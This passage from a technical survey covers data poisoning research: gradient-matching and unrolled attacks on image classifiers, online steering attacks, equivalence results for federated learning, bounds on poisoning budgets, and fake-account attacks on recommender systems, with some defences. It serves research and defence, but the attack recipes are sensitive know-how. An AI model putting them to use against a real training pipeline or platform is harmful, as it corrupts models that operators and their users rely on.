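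Unrolling relies heavily on the last two assumptions, that the attacker can imitate the learner and that the starting point and data order stay the same, because its derivatives describe one particular training run. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) found that poison designed on a single surrogate network became fitted to that network at that point in its training, and failed to steer a newly initialized one.

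MetaPoison therefore approximates a solution using 24 surrogate networks, each at a different stage of training, instead of solving the problem exactly for any one run. In every round, each surrogate takes two training steps on data that include the poison, and the program measures how close the surrogate is to giving the target picture the wrong label. The program averages this measure over all 24, differentiates back through the two steps, and adjusts the poison. Each surrogate then trains a little further on clean data, and any that has finished training restarts from new random parameters. Over 60 rounds, the program tunes the poison to work on many networks at many stages of training. Differentiating through only two steps helps, because using more would tie the poison more closely to a particular run.

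Huang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. They altered 500 of them (1%) in ways that are hard to see, and left every label correct. A typical aim was to have one particular bird classified as a dog. Victim networks that started from their own random parameters gave the wrong label in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the network's design and the pair of classes. When the victim instead started from a pretrained network that the attacker also had, altering about 25 pictures was enough for the attack to succeed every time. The difference between 25 and 500 gives a rough idea of how many more pictures the attacker has to alter when the starting point is unknown.

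Poison made on one network design often worked on another, but not equally well in both directions. Poison made on ResNet20, a common type of image network, worked more than 70% of the time on two other designs, while poison made on VGG13, an older type, worked much less often on ResNet20.

### Matching gradients instead

Suppose a clean-label attacker wants a picture of an otter classified as a dog. They can't add the otter to the training set with the label "dog", but may be able to alter some dog pictures so that their gradients point the same way as the gradient of the mislabelled otter. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, built an attack on this idea. It minimises

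B = 1 − cos(g_target, g_poison)

where g_target is the gradient of the loss on the target picture with the attacker's label, and g_poison is the sum of the gradients of the altered pictures with their correct labels. The cosine is 1 when the two point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. The attacker takes one network already trained on clean data, holds its parameters still, and changes only the pictures. This requires neither retraining nor unrolling, and the attacker doesn't need the rest of the victim's dataset.

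In a linear model, one picture's gradient is a multiple of the picture, so a single planted picture could match the target's gradient only by resembling the target. A deep network constrains the attacker less, because a small change to a picture's pixels can greatly change its features. When Koh and Liang attacked the dog-and-fish network, they found that changing a picture's pixels by less than 1% of the typical distance between a picture and the centre of its class moved its last-layer features by about the full typical distance, as measured in those features.

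Matching can work because, while the cosine between the training gradient and the gradient of the attacker's loss is positive and the steps are small enough, each step that lowers the training loss also lowers the attacker's loss, which is the loss on the mislabelled target. If the victim moves its parameters by −η times the training gradient, the attacker's loss changes by about −η times the product of the two gradients' lengths and the cosine between them. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the cosine stays above some positive number after some point in training, training approaches a point where the gradient of the attacker's loss is zero.

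The condition on the cosine is the weak point, because the attacker arranges it at one set of parameters while the victim passes through thousands of others. The proof doesn't guarantee that the alignment carries over, so the team measured it. The cosine stayed positive on average throughout training in a network trained on the poison, but turned negative after the early part of training in one trained on clean data. This is good evidence for the mechanism, though it comes from one type of network.

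The attack succeeded in 90% of trials against ResNet-18, a larger relative of ResNet20, with 1% of CIFAR-10 altered and each colour value changed by at most 16 out of 255. When the team ran MetaPoison under similar conditions, it succeeded in 42.5%. Each victim model started from new random parameters and received its training data in a new order, so the attack still works well when those two things change.

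The attack is more sensitive to other wrong assumptions about the victim's training. Many developers randomly crop and flip pictures during training, and when the attacker had not planned for this, success fell from 100% to 32.5%. Simulating the crops and flips while designing the poison brought it back to 91%. On a stricter benchmark, with changes of at most 8, poison designed on ResNet-18 worked in 45% of trials on that network, 36% on a similar one and 8% on VGG11, which has a quite different design. Adding networks of all three types to the surrogates raised success on VGG11 to 35%. A wrong guess about the architecture can therefore ruin the attack, but an attacker who can list the likely candidates can reduce that risk by designing the poison on all of them.

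Gradient matching also takes far less computing time. Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would need over 500 days on one graphics processor to poison ImageNet, which has more than a million training pictures, while their own attack took less than four hours. It succeeded in about 80% of trials on ResNet-18 with 0.05% of the pictures altered. Both teams also attacked Google's Cloud AutoML, a service that trained models for customers without revealing how. MetaPoison succeeded there more than 15% of the time with 0.5% of CIFAR-10 altered. Gradient matching, tested with ImageNet, made the attacker's label the service's first choice in one run out of five. Researchers have since tried gradient matching on systems that learn to play Atari games.

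### Exact gradients at scale

In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) returned to differentiating the whole training run, after several years in which the shortcuts looked like the only option for large networks. Their program saves a few states from training and replays short stretches to recover the ones in between, so its storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. It can compute exact derivatives through thousands of steps for models with billions of parameters.

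For standard training procedures, exact derivatives were often infinite and generally useless as a guide, because a slight change in the data could produce a quite different model. The team made the procedure smoother by changes such as widening the network and scaling down its final output, which lowered accuracy slightly. With 2.5% of CIFAR-10 under the attacker's control, poisoning this smoother procedure cut accuracy on ordinary test pictures from 92% to 78%. The best earlier attack of this sort, by Lu, Kamath and Yu, had reduced it only to 91%.

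The deep networks that Muñoz-González and colleagues tested in 2017 probably seemed resilient at least partly because the attack was weak. Damaging a deep network's overall performance is still harder than changing its answer on one picture, which has been done by poisoning 1% of the training data or less.

The assumptions are demanding, however. Replaying a stretch of training only works if it produces the same result each time, so Engstrom and colleagues fix the data order and all other randomness while they compute the derivatives. They also assume the attacker has the victim's learning algorithm, and they modify that algorithm to make it smooth. An outsider can't modify the victim's training procedure, so they would have to design the poison on a smooth surrogate, and it might not transfer to the victim's model.

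### Poisoning as steering

All these attackers prepare their data and then wait. Some systems learn continuously from a stream of clicks or purchases, and an attacker who can watch the model change can correct course along the way. Zhang, Zhu and Lessard (2019), in *Online Data Poisoning Attacks*, treat this as a problem in optimal control, the branch of mathematics used to steer aircraft and run chemical plants. At each step an honest data point zₜ arrives, the attacker replaces it with aₜ, and the victim updates:

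θₜ₊₁ = f(θₜ, aₜ)

The state of the system is the pair (θₜ, zₜ), and aₜ is the control. The attacker looks for a rule that chooses aₜ from the state so as to minimise the expected value of

Σₜ γᵗ [λ · (distance of θₜ from the attacker's goal) + (size of the change from zₜ to aₜ)]

The weight λ sets how much the attacker values reaching the goal relative to limiting changes to the data, and γ discounts later steps, as in reinforcement learning. Unlike the bilevel problem, which counts only the end of training, this formulation counts every step, so a change now is worth making if it avoids larger changes later.

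The attacker doesn't know which data will arrive next, and so can't compute the expected value. The team tested two methods. The first draws imaginary future data from the points seen so far, plans the best changes for the next several steps, carries out only the first change, and then plans again. The second trains a reinforcement learner to carry out the attack.

In a small test, the victim was sorting numbers into two clusters whose true centres were −1 and +1. Its estimates started at −2 and +2, and the attacker wanted to move them to −3 and +3. With no attack, the total cost was 3,643. An attacker who minimised the cost of each step separately reduced it only to 3,372, because a large change adds more to the cost of any single step than it takes away. An attacker who planned ahead reduced it to 1,265, and one who used reinforcement learning reduced it to 1,267. A hypothetical attacker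 who knew all the future data reached 1,256. The successful attackers made large changes early to move the estimates to the goal, then small ones to hold them there.

The pattern was similar on ten streams of real data. Planning matched the all-knowing attacker in the seven tests where it could look 80 steps ahead. In the other three, limits on computing time allowed it to look only 20 steps ahead, and the reinforcement learner did better than planning.

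Zhang, Zhu and Lessard also proved a bound on how much an attacker's total cost can increase because the attacker doesn't know the future data. The increase is at most γCε/(1 − γ)², where C is the highest possible cost of one step and ε measures the error in the attacker's estimate of the data. For the γ of 0.99 that they used, this is 9,900Cε. The total cost can never exceed 100C, so the bound is informative only when ε is below about 0.01. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem that an attacker doesn't need to know the future data.

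A steering attacker doesn't have to predict the starting point or the order of the data, but needs more access. The planner must know the update rule f, and therefore the victim's architecture. The reinforcement learner doesn't need f, but it must still observe the parameters after each update, which few outsiders could do. The attacker must also keep up the attack. In the clustering test, the all-knowing attacker reduced its effort about 20 steps before the end, and the clean data began to pull the estimates back.

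The victims in these tests were small, with at most 30 numbers per data point. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and Zhu (2019) doubted that the reinforcement learner could handle the 784 pixels of a digit image, because the method they used had previously controlled at most 12 numbers at once. They also assumed that honest data arrive independently of what the victim has learned, and left open how to attack a victim that selects its own data.

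## Can bad data do everything that bad gradients can?

A gradient attacker can send any numbers, while a data poisoner can only send gradients that feasible data produce. Many of the worst results about dishonest participants concern gradient attacks, so it matters how many of them also hold for data poisoning.

An attacker who can send one arbitrary gradient can control a plain average. Suppose there are n participants, including the attacker, the honest gradients add up to S, and the attacker wants the average to be v. The attacker sends nv − S, and the average becomes (S + nv − S)/n = v. In the earlier example with nine honest labels of 1, the honest gradients at θ = 0 add up to −9. With a learning rate of 0.1, an attacker who wants to move θ to −5 in a single step needs an average of 50, so it sends 509. With more honest participants, the attack still works but the attacker has to send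 a larger number. Bouaziz and colleagues cite a 2017 proof by Blanchard and colleagues that a single malicious machine can make a model trained by averaging gradients useless.

A poisoner can also bring θ to −5 in this example by planting the label −59, which makes the ten labels average −5. This takes longer, since θ covers only a tenth of the remaining distance at each step and has reached −3.3 after ten steps. The poisoner can't change the attack partway through, because the planted label determines its gradient at every value of θ.

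### The equivalence theorem

Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that in one family of systems the two attackers can bring a model to the same places. The family is personalised federated learning, in which each user has a local model fitted to their own data, and a global model links the users together. Training minimises

Σₙ Lₙ(θₙ) + λ Σₙ ‖ρ − θₙ‖²

where θₙ is user n's local model, Lₙ is its loss on that user's data, ρ is the global model, and λ sets how strongly the local and global models pull on each other. In each round, every user sends the gradient 2λ(ρ − θₙ), and the server moves ρ against the sum. As λ grows, the local models merge with the global one, and the system becomes ordinary federated learning.

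According to the theorem, with the other users' data held fixed, an attacker can steer ρ to a target with gradients that converge if and only if the attacker can do it with data. Steering with data means that for any margin of error, some dataset from the attacker would bring the trained ρ within that margin of the target. The theorem requires convex losses and a constant learning rate. It also requires that honest users can recover their own models. If a user has enough data generated by some model, the user's local model must end up as close to that model as desired, with high probability, whatever other users submit. Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that linear and logistic regression meet this last condition.

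The proof uses a third kind of attack, the model attack, in which the attacker fixes its local model at a chosen value and otherwise follows the rules. Suppose a gradient attack has settled, with ρ at the target and the attacker sending g. A user who follows the rules and has local model θₛ would send 2λ(ρ − θₛ), so the attacker gets the same result by fixing θₛ at the target minus g/(2λ). To achieve this with data poisoning, the attacker makes up many inputs and labels them with the model θₛ. The recovery condition helps the attacker here, because the system learns a local model close to θₛ, and a small error in that model causes only a small error in ρ. It is easier to show that data poisoning is also a gradient attack, since any poisoned dataset leads to some local model, and that model's gradients are themselves a gradient attack.

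The example fits this scheme if λ is ½ and nine honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 1. Each honest gradient is then ρ − 1. At ρ = −5, the nine honest gradients add up to −54, so the attacker's gradient settles at 54. The matching local model is −5 − 54 = −59. If the local models predict y as θx, the attacker can submit points such as (1, −59) and (0.5, −29.5).

The theorem puts no limit on how much data the attacker needs, or how strange the data may look. In linear regression with the squared term above, one data point is enough, but the size of its input must grow in proportion to the number of users and its label in proportion to the square of that number. A basic outlier check could catch such a point. The attacker could instead use many points with inputs of ordinary size, but their number would grow with the square of the number of users.

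Farhadkhani and colleagues also tested a linear classifier of handwritten digits. The attacker wanted it to read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. Ten honest users had 60,000 images in total, and the attacker succeeded with 2,000. However, the attacker's images had pixel values outside the valid range, and an attack restricted to valid images needed many more.

Deep networks do not meet the recovery condition, because swapping two neurons, along with their connections, changes a network's parameters but not its behaviour. No amount of data can therefore determine a unique set of parameters. The theorem still applies to a network's last layer if the earlier layers are fixed and the attacker can produce inputs with the internal features they want.

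### Guessing the other gradients

To send nv − S, an attacker has to know S, the sum of the honest gradients. The counter-gradient attack, from the same paper, estimates it from the previous round. The attacker knows how far the global model moved and what it sent itself, so it can work out what the others must have sent:

estimated sum = (ρₜ₋₁ − ρₜ)/η − (attacker's previous gradient)

The attacker then sends the gradient that would take ρ to the target if the others sent the same gradients again. In the example, the server now adds gradients instead of averaging them, so a learning rate of 0.01 gives the same steps as 0.1 did before. The attacker has no estimate of the others' gradients in the first round and sends 500, which moves the model from 0 to −4.91. In the next four rounds, the model moves to −4.56, −5.03, −4.96 and −5.01.

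Farhadkhani and colleagues proved that the attack reaches its target if the losses are convex and smooth and the learning rate is small enough. In the example, a learning rate of 0.1 is too large. The honest gradients change so much between rounds that the attacker's estimates are badly out of date, and the model swings further and further from −5.

A different regulariser, the term that links the local models to the global one, gives a simple protection. If λ√(1 + ‖ρ − θₙ‖²) replaces the squared distance, each user's gradient becomes

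λ(ρ − θₙ) / √(1 + ‖ρ − θₙ‖²)

which is never longer than λ, however far apart the two models are. The server can ignore anything longer, because no rule-abiding user could have sent it. In the example, the attacker can now move the global model only from 1 to 0.89, whether it sends gradients or data. When the team ran the counter-gradient attack on the digit classifier, it succeeded against the squared term and failed against a close relative of this one, λ‖ρ − θₙ‖.

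The protection is weaker when honest users disagree. If five of the nine want 1 and the other four want −1, the global model settles at about 0.2 without an attacker and at about −0.1 with one. Some of this weakness is unavoidable, because with F dishonest users among N, no algorithm can guarantee that the global model's distance from the honest average will be less than F/(N − F) times the largest distance between two honest users' models. For 10 dishonest users in 100, this limit is 11% of that largest distance. Other researchers had already proved this kind of limit for dishonest machines, and the equivalence theorem extends it to dishonest data.

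### When the server filters gradients

A company that accepts only data might suspect that defences built for arbitrary gradients are excessive. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, concluded that they are not. ("Byzantine" is computer scientists' term for participants who may send anything.) They considered n machines, of which f are corrupt, and showed that poisoned data alone can force an error of the order of

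(f/n) · (ζ²/μ)

where ζ² measures how much the honest machines' gradients differ from one another, and μ measures how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. They then showed that a known defence keeps the error to the same order even when the corrupt machines send arbitrary gradients. For each parameter, this defence drops the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. The freedom to send any gradient therefore increases the unavoidable error by a constant factor at most. The result covers many convex losses and some non-convex ones.

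That error concerns how well the model fits the honest machines' data. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, found a gap between bad data and bad gradients in how well the model does on new data. They measured stability, which is how much replacing one honest training example can change the trained model's loss on any point. A model that depends heavily on single examples may do much worse on new data than on its training data.

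When f of n machines are corrupt, poisoned data add instability proportional to f/(n − f), for convex losses and one near-optimal filter. If at least a third of the machines are corrupt, arbitrary gradients add instability at least proportional to √(f/(n − 2f)). As the corrupt share approaches one half, the first expression approaches 1, while the second keeps growing. With 49 of 100 machines corrupt, the expressions equal 0.96 and about 5. Their constant factors are unknown, so only their growth can be compared.

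The proof for gradients uses an attacker who watches the honest machines. Half of these send C, the largest gradient the loss allows, and half send −C. The attacker's machines all send the same value, at least twice C, chosen so that the filter keeps them and discards every machine that sends −C. If a single honest example changes, the attacker switches to a huge value, and training produces a very different model. A poisoner can't send values that large, because no data point yields a gradient above C, and it can't react to the change, because its dataset is fixed before training. This doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, which lets the attacker choose its data based on everyone else's. Boudou and colleagues have no strong lower bound for gradient attacks when fewer than a third of the machines are corrupt, which is probably the more common situation.

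### Neural networks

For deep networks, the evidence comes from experiments. Earlier researchers usually let gradient attackers act at every step but made data poisoners prepare their data once, so it was hard to tell whether bad data were weaker than bad gradients or the poisoners just had less access. Bouaziz and colleagues gave both kinds of attacker the same access. Each sees the current weights, has some images from the same source as the training data, and adds new poison to every batch.

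The attacker first works out which gradient it would like to send. In the "gradient ascent" attack, this gradient makes the batch's average gradient point in the opposite direction to the clean average, so that updates undo the training. In the "orthogonal" attack, it makes the batch's average perpendicular to the clean one, which should stall training. In "Little is Enough", the attacker shifts the clean average, for each parameter, by z standard deviations of the clean gradients.

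It then looks for pictures that produce this gradient, a technique called gradient inversion. Starting from some initial pictures, it adjusts the pixels step by step to bring their gradient closer to the target, and resets any pixel that leaves the valid range. Researchers developed gradient inversion to break privacy in federated learning by reconstructing a user's pictures from the gradients the user sent. A solution must exist in that setting because real pictures produced the gradient, but there may be no pictures that produce a given malicious gradient.

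The main target was an image network with 1.6 million parameters, trained for 50 passes through the CIFAR-10 training data. When the attacker could send gradients, a contamination level of 1% was enough for each of the three attacks to reduce accuracy to about 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. This was true with both SGD, the plain update rule, and Adam.

Bad data did less damage than bad gradients, but could still ruin training. With SGD and 1% contamination, the Little is Enough attack made three of the four training runs diverge, using only valid images. At that level, the other two attacks slowed training slightly at most. With Adam, training slowed but did not collapse. Without poison, the network reached its best accuracy, 67.1%, in epoch 4. When gradient-ascent poison made up 20% of each batch, its best accuracy was 61.2%, in epoch 34.

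Arbitrary gradients had ruined the same network under Adam with 1% contamination, so this is the clearest gap between gradients and data in the experiments. However, the search may have missed valid pictures that could have caused a collapse. Adam also doesn't protect every network, since small vision transformers trained with it collapsed under gradient-ascent and orthogonal poison at high levels of contamination.

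Multi-Krum, which averages only the gradients closest to their neighbours, gave partial protection. Bouaziz and colleagues set it to tolerate 10% bad gradients. At 5% contamination, it let through about 0.02% of the gradient-ascent poison but 91% of the Little is Enough poison. The latter gets through because honest gradients scatter around their average in all directions. If z is below 1, the malicious gradient is closer to that average than a typical honest one is, so a rule that discards distant gradients tends to keep it. The malicious gradients still shift the average because they all deviate in the same direction, while the honest deviations largely cancel.

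In that test, the Little is Enough poison drastically reduced the model's accuracy despite the filter. But poison that passed the filter did not always succeed, and overall Multi-Krum made the network more robust while slightly reducing its accuracy. The filter stopped helping once contamination exceeded the tolerance. At 20% contamination, it also let through 91% of the gradient-ascent poison.

The damage also depended on the feasible set. The poison did the most damage when pixels could take any value, less when the pictures had to be valid image files, and the least when each had to be almost identical to a real picture. An attacker whose pictures must pass human inspection would face the last constraint.

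Bouaziz and colleagues call their setting "an impractical threat model for now". Few outsiders could read a model's weights after every step and insert new pictures before the next one. They left open how well the attack would work with a surrogate in place of the real weights, with pictures from a different source, or with fewer chances to intervene. Engstrom and colleagues fixed their poison before training, and it did serious damage but came nowhere near causing a collapse.

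### Which parameters can data reach?

Some sets of parameters are out of reach for a poisoner with a given budget, however much the poisoner knows. A short argument gives a minimum number of planted points. Training ends at the attacker's target only if no other model has a lower total loss on the clean and planted data together. Compare the target with some other model that fits the clean data better. The planted points have to make up the difference, and each can contribute only so much. The number of planted points must therefore be at least

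(target's loss on the clean data − other model's loss on the clean data) / (largest gap, at any feasible point, between the other model's loss and the target's)

and this must hold for every other model. Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence*, proved a version of this bound that also covers regularisation.

They paired the bound with an attack that adds poisoned points one at a time. At each step, the attacker trains a model on the clean data and the poison so far, then adds the feasible point where this model's loss exceeds the target model's by the most. If the labels in the nine-label example must lie between −1 and 1, and the target is θ = 0, the attack adds −1 every time and reaches the target after nine points. The bound is also nine, so no attack could use fewer. More generally, for convex losses with suitable regularisation,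 the largest remaining gap in loss shrinks at least as fast as (log T)/T, where T is the number of poisoned points.

On real data, the number of poisoned points an attack uses can be close to the minimum necessary. Suya and colleagues attacked a linear support vector machine that predicted from census data whether people had high incomes. They aimed to produce a model that wrongly assigned a high income to everyone in one group of low earners. The attack came very close to this target by adding 1,866 points to 15,682 clean ones, and the lower bound was 1,667. For a classifier of the digits 1 and 7, with a target error of about 5%, the attack used 1,737 points and the lower bound was 874, so a more efficient attack may exist. Both attacks added more than one point for every ten clean ones.

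For classifiers such as logistic regression, Lu and colleagues used the limited outward push described earlier to derive a threshold that an attacker or defender can calculate without training anything. The threshold is the dot product of the target parameters and the average clean gradient at the target, divided by 0.28. If it is positive, it is the minimum number of planted points per clean point needed to reach the target. When they chose targets that misclassify every point in a toy dataset, accuracy fell from 100% to 0% only once the planted data reached the threshold.

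With ten classes, the divisor rises from 0.28 to about 1.1. For neural networks, meeting the threshold is necessary for reaching the target but does not guarantee it. One target that Lu and colleagues chose for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 would have reduced accuracy by 21.7 percentage points. By their formula, reaching it takes at least a third as many planted pictures as clean ones.

An attacker who can't reach the target parameters can still do the damage they want, because many other parameters would also cause it. With only 3% as many poisoned images as clean ones, an attack aimed at the same target never reached it, but the network still lost 13.7 points of accuracy.

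The planted pictures in that test could have pixel values outside the normal range. On handwritten digits, 3% poisoning with such pictures lowered a logistic classifier's accuracy by 22.8 points, but by only 11.3 points when the pixels had to stay within the range of the clean data. This difference may partly explain why Engstrom and colleagues measured a much smaller effect from the same attack.

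The damage poisoning can do also depends on the clean data. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four leading attacks on linear classifiers, adding poisoned points equal to 3% of the number of clean ones. The error rate rose by less than 4 percentage points for telling the digits 1 from 7 or 6 from 9, by about 9 points for telling dogs from fish, and by more than 30 points for Enron, a collection of emails used to train spam filters. The four attacks were about equally effective on any given dataset, which suggests that the differences come from the data.

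The team proved that a linear classifier trained on normally distributed data can resist even the best possible attack if the two classes are far apart, each class is tightly clustered, and the feasible set is small. The boundary between such classes can shift some way before it crosses many examples, and a small feasible set limits how much each planted point can move it. The same properties largely explained the results on real datasets.

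A low error rate before the attack doesn't reliably show that a classifier will resist poisoning. When the team removed the 3% of Enron emails closest to the boundary, the attacks still raised the error by more than 30 points. The distance between the classes depends on the features the classifier receives, so a developer has some control over it. The team suggests that better features could make the same task harder to poison.

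## What changes when the learner is a recommender system?

If a film site uses matrix factorisation, an attacker who opens fifty fake accounts and rates a film can change the list of numbers that the model learns for that film. The model uses the same list to predict every user's rating of the film, so the attacker can affect other users' predictions without being able to edit their ratings.

Suppose each list has two numbers. A film's list is v = (1, 1) and a fake user's list is u = (2, 1), so the program predicts a rating of u·v = 3. The attacker has given the film a 5. The gradient for the film's list is (3 − 5) · (2, 1) = (−4, −2), and one training step with a learning rate of 0.1 gives

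v′ = (1, 1) − 0.1 · (−4, −2) = (1.4, 1.2)

Three real users have never rated the film, and their own lists stay the same in this step. Two of their predicted ratings rise anyway:

| Real user's list | Predicted rating before | Predicted rating after |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 3 | 4.2 |
| (1, 2) | 3 | 3.8 |
| (−1, 2) | 1 | 1 |

Each rise is 0.2 times the product of the real user's list and the fake user's list. The third user's list is at right angles to the fake one, so the product is zero. Which users the attack affects therefore depends partly on how the fake user rates other films, which researchers call filler items.

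Raising an item's predicted rating only matters if it changes the recommendations. If a site shows each user one film, and each user's best alternative has a predicted rating of 4, only users with a predicted rating above 4 for the attacker's film will see it. Most studies therefore report a hit rate, the share of real users who get the target item among their top 10, 20 or 50 recommendations.

### From hand-made profiles to optimised ones

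Early fake profiles involved no optimisation. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, added 25 to 100 fake accounts to a film dataset with 7,463 real users. In their better attack, each fake account gave the target films the top rating and rated every other film close to that film's average rating, to resemble as many real users as possible.

Lam and Riedl used fake accounts to promote 22 target films on two recommenders, neither of which trained by gradient steps. The first predicted a person's rating from the ratings of the 20 most similar users. With 100 fake accounts, the average number of target films in a person's top 40 rose from 0.57 to about 11.5. The second used the 20 most similar films that the person had rated, and the same attack raised the number only from 0.24 to about 0.5. When they tried to demote the targets on the second recommender,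 using accounts with random ratings for the other films, the targets appeared more often than before. None of the attacks raised the average prediction error by more than 0.023 of a star, so an operator who watched only overall accuracy would probably not have noticed them.

In 2016, Li and colleagues used gradient ascent to design fake user profiles. Their program chose each fake user's items at random, then adjusted the ratings to raise the attacker's score. That score could be the error across all predictions, the predicted rating of one film, or that film's rating minus a penalty for changing other predictions, to make the attack less noticeable. A second version of the attack kept the fake ratings near each film's usual mean and spread. It was slightly less effective, but a statistical test that could tell the first version's fake users from real ones failed on the second.

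Li and colleagues measured predicted ratings, which can change without changing anyone's recommendations. Fang, Gong and Liu (2020), in *Influence Function based Data Poisoning Attacks to Top-N Recommender Systems*, tried to change the top-10 lists themselves. They built fake users one at a time, looking for ratings that would lift the target item above those already in real users' lists. They used influence functions to pick the 400 real users who most affected the target item's predicted ratings, and optimised for those users alone.

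Researchers added 58 fake accounts to data from the review site Yelp, equal to 0.5% of the number of real accounts. Each fake account rated the target item and 20 filler items. The target's hit rate rose from 0.15% to 22.6%, compared with 16.2% and 17.6% for the two attacks by Li and colleagues. The influence functions contributed little, since optimising for all real users instead gave 23.0%. In the other nine tests, they raised the hit rate by less than two percentage points.

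This attack looks less cheap if one counts ratings instead of users. The Yelp data contain about 20 ratings per item, so 58 fake top ratings would make up about three-quarters of all the ratings for an average target. The formula that Fang and colleagues used for an item's response to a fake rating m shows why this matters:

∂v/∂m = (λI + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ)⁻¹ u

Here u is the fake user's list, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the strength of a penalty that keeps the numbers in the lists small. The sum runs over everyone who rated the item, including the fake user. This is the earlier inverse-Hessian formula, applied to one item's list. If every user's list were the single number 1 and λ were zero, the response would be one divided by the number of raters, as in the example with nine honest labels. The rest of the dataset does little to limit the fake user's effect on an item that few people have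 rated.

Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, attacked a neural-network recommender. Retraining the network after every small change to a fake profile would have taken too long, so they trained a copy of the recommender with an extra loss term that favoured the target item, to make the copy resemble a system after a successful attack. They then gave each fake user the items the copy predicted that user would like. To connect the target item with many different items, they made items they had already used less likely to be chosen again.

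With fake accounts equal to 5% of real ones, the new attack raised the hit rate for randomly chosen targets from 0.25% to 1.5% on a small film dataset and from 0.24% to 2.4% on a music dataset. Fake users with random filler items reached 0.8% and 2.2%, so optimisation helped substantially with films but very little with music. On a larger film dataset, the new attack reached 0.99% and random fillers 0.69%. The attack by Li and colleagues, built for plain matrix factorisation, reached only 0.60%, which suggests that optimising for the wrong model may be less effective than not optimising.

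In all these tests, the fake users rated the target. When Huang, Mu and colleagues instead used the copy's predictions to choose whether each fake user did so, their attack's hit rate on the small film dataset fell to 0.64%, still well above the original 0.25%, and the other attacks had almost no effect. Most of a fake profile's effect seems to come from its rating of the target.

### The missing part of the gradient

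The attacker's score A depends on the fake data X in two ways. The chain rule gives

dA/dX = ∂A/∂X + (∂A/∂θ) · (dθ/dX)

The direct term, ∂A/∂X, is the effect of changing the fake data while the trained parameters θ stay fixed. The other term is the effect that passes through training. In matrix factorisation trained by gradient steps, the prediction for a real user is u·v, which does not include the fake data, so the direct term is zero and the whole effect passes through training.

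The studies by Li and colleagues and by Fang and colleagues included only part of the training term. Both let the target's list respond to a fake rating, as the formula above shows, but held the real users' lists fixed. In full training, a change in a film's list creates new errors for the people who have rated it, so their lists change too, as do the lists of other films they have rated. Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, argued that four earlier studies, including these two, had completely ignored the training term, which is too strong a criticism of these two.

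Holding users' numbers fixed when estimating the effect of a fake rating can greatly overstate that effect. In a small example, one real user and one fake user have each rated a film 1, and each user and the film are represented by a single number. The loss is half the squared error plus 0.05 times the sum of the squared numbers, and training ends with a predicted rating of 0.93 for the real user. If the attacker raises the fake rating to 1.1, the real user's predicted rating rises by 0.046 with both users' numbers held fixed. With full retraining it rises by only 0.003, because the film's number goes up and the real user's number comes down to compensate. Attackers mostly want to reach people who have not rated the film, and those people have no rating of their own to limit the change in the prediction. The error from holding users' numbers fixed may then be smaller, but the attacker can't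 know this without calculating the full response.

Tang and colleagues calculated the gradient by unrolling the training run. They tested the attack on artificial data with 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items, using a surrogate model identical to the victim. When they backpropagated through all 100 training steps, the target item appeared in the top 10 recommendations for 56.8% of real users. Backpropagating through only about 5% of the steps reduced this to 36.8% but required much less memory and computation. The recommender's accuracy on other items barely changed.

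The gain was less clear for another surrogate that Tang and colleagues built. This one takes an item's whole column of clicks as input, including the fake clicks, so its direct term is not zero. On the artificial data, adding part of the training term improved the attack considerably, but the exact gradient did not give the best result. They suggested that a little noise helps the search escape poor local solutions. On real data from Gowalla, a service where people checked in at places they visited, unrolling this surrogate mostly did not improve on the direct term alone.

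The attack that unrolled matrix factorisation did better on Gowalla than the earlier shortcut in most cases. The two attacks also trained their surrogates by different methods, so the term missing from the shortcut may not account for the whole difference.

### Clicks come in whole numbers

An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, but a fake user either clicks on an item or doesn't. Star ratings have a few more levels, and most of the table of users and items is blank. In the artificial test above, the fake users had 30,000 yes-or-no entries in total, which allows 2^30,000 different datasets, too many for any attacker to try. The gradient only describes the effect of changes smaller than any the attacker can make to these entries.

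Attackers usually treat the entries as continuous, follow the gradient, and round at the end or after each step. Tang and colleagues turned every value of 0.2 or more into a click. Fang and colleagues used the optimised ratings only to choose the 20 filler items, then drew new ratings from a normal distribution around each item's average to make the accounts look ordinary.

Rounding a profile's entries to 0 or 1 can make the attack less effective. If the attacker's score peaks when an entry is 0.3, both permitted values may score lower than 0.3, and 1 may score lower than 0. The attacker has to test the rounded profiles because the gradient no longer guarantees an improvement after rounding.

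The number of items in a profile is another whole-number choice, and more isn't always better. Huang, Mu and colleagues found that on the small film dataset their attack worked best with 20 filler items and grew weaker with more. They suspected that some of the extra items were competing with the target for places in people's recommendations.

### Designing fake users for a hidden recommender

On many sites, ratings, reviews or lists of followers are public, so an attacker can often collect much of the training data. Platforms rarely disclose their algorithms, though, so the attacker usually has to rely on a surrogate model.

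An attacker's small mistake about the victim's model may not weaken the attack much. When Huang, Mu and colleagues changed the number of layers in the victim's network, their attack on the small film dataset still reached a hit rate of 1.5%. Tang and colleagues tested larger mismatches on Gowalla, with 131 fake accounts for about 13,100 real users. They designed the accounts using matrix factorisation and counted a hit if any of five popular places appeared in a person's top 50. The hit rate rose from 10.1% to 14.1% when the victim also used matrix factorisation, but only from 11.8% to 12.5% on a neural recommender. On a recommender that looks for similar items and uses no gradient training, it rose from 15.0% to 25.5%.

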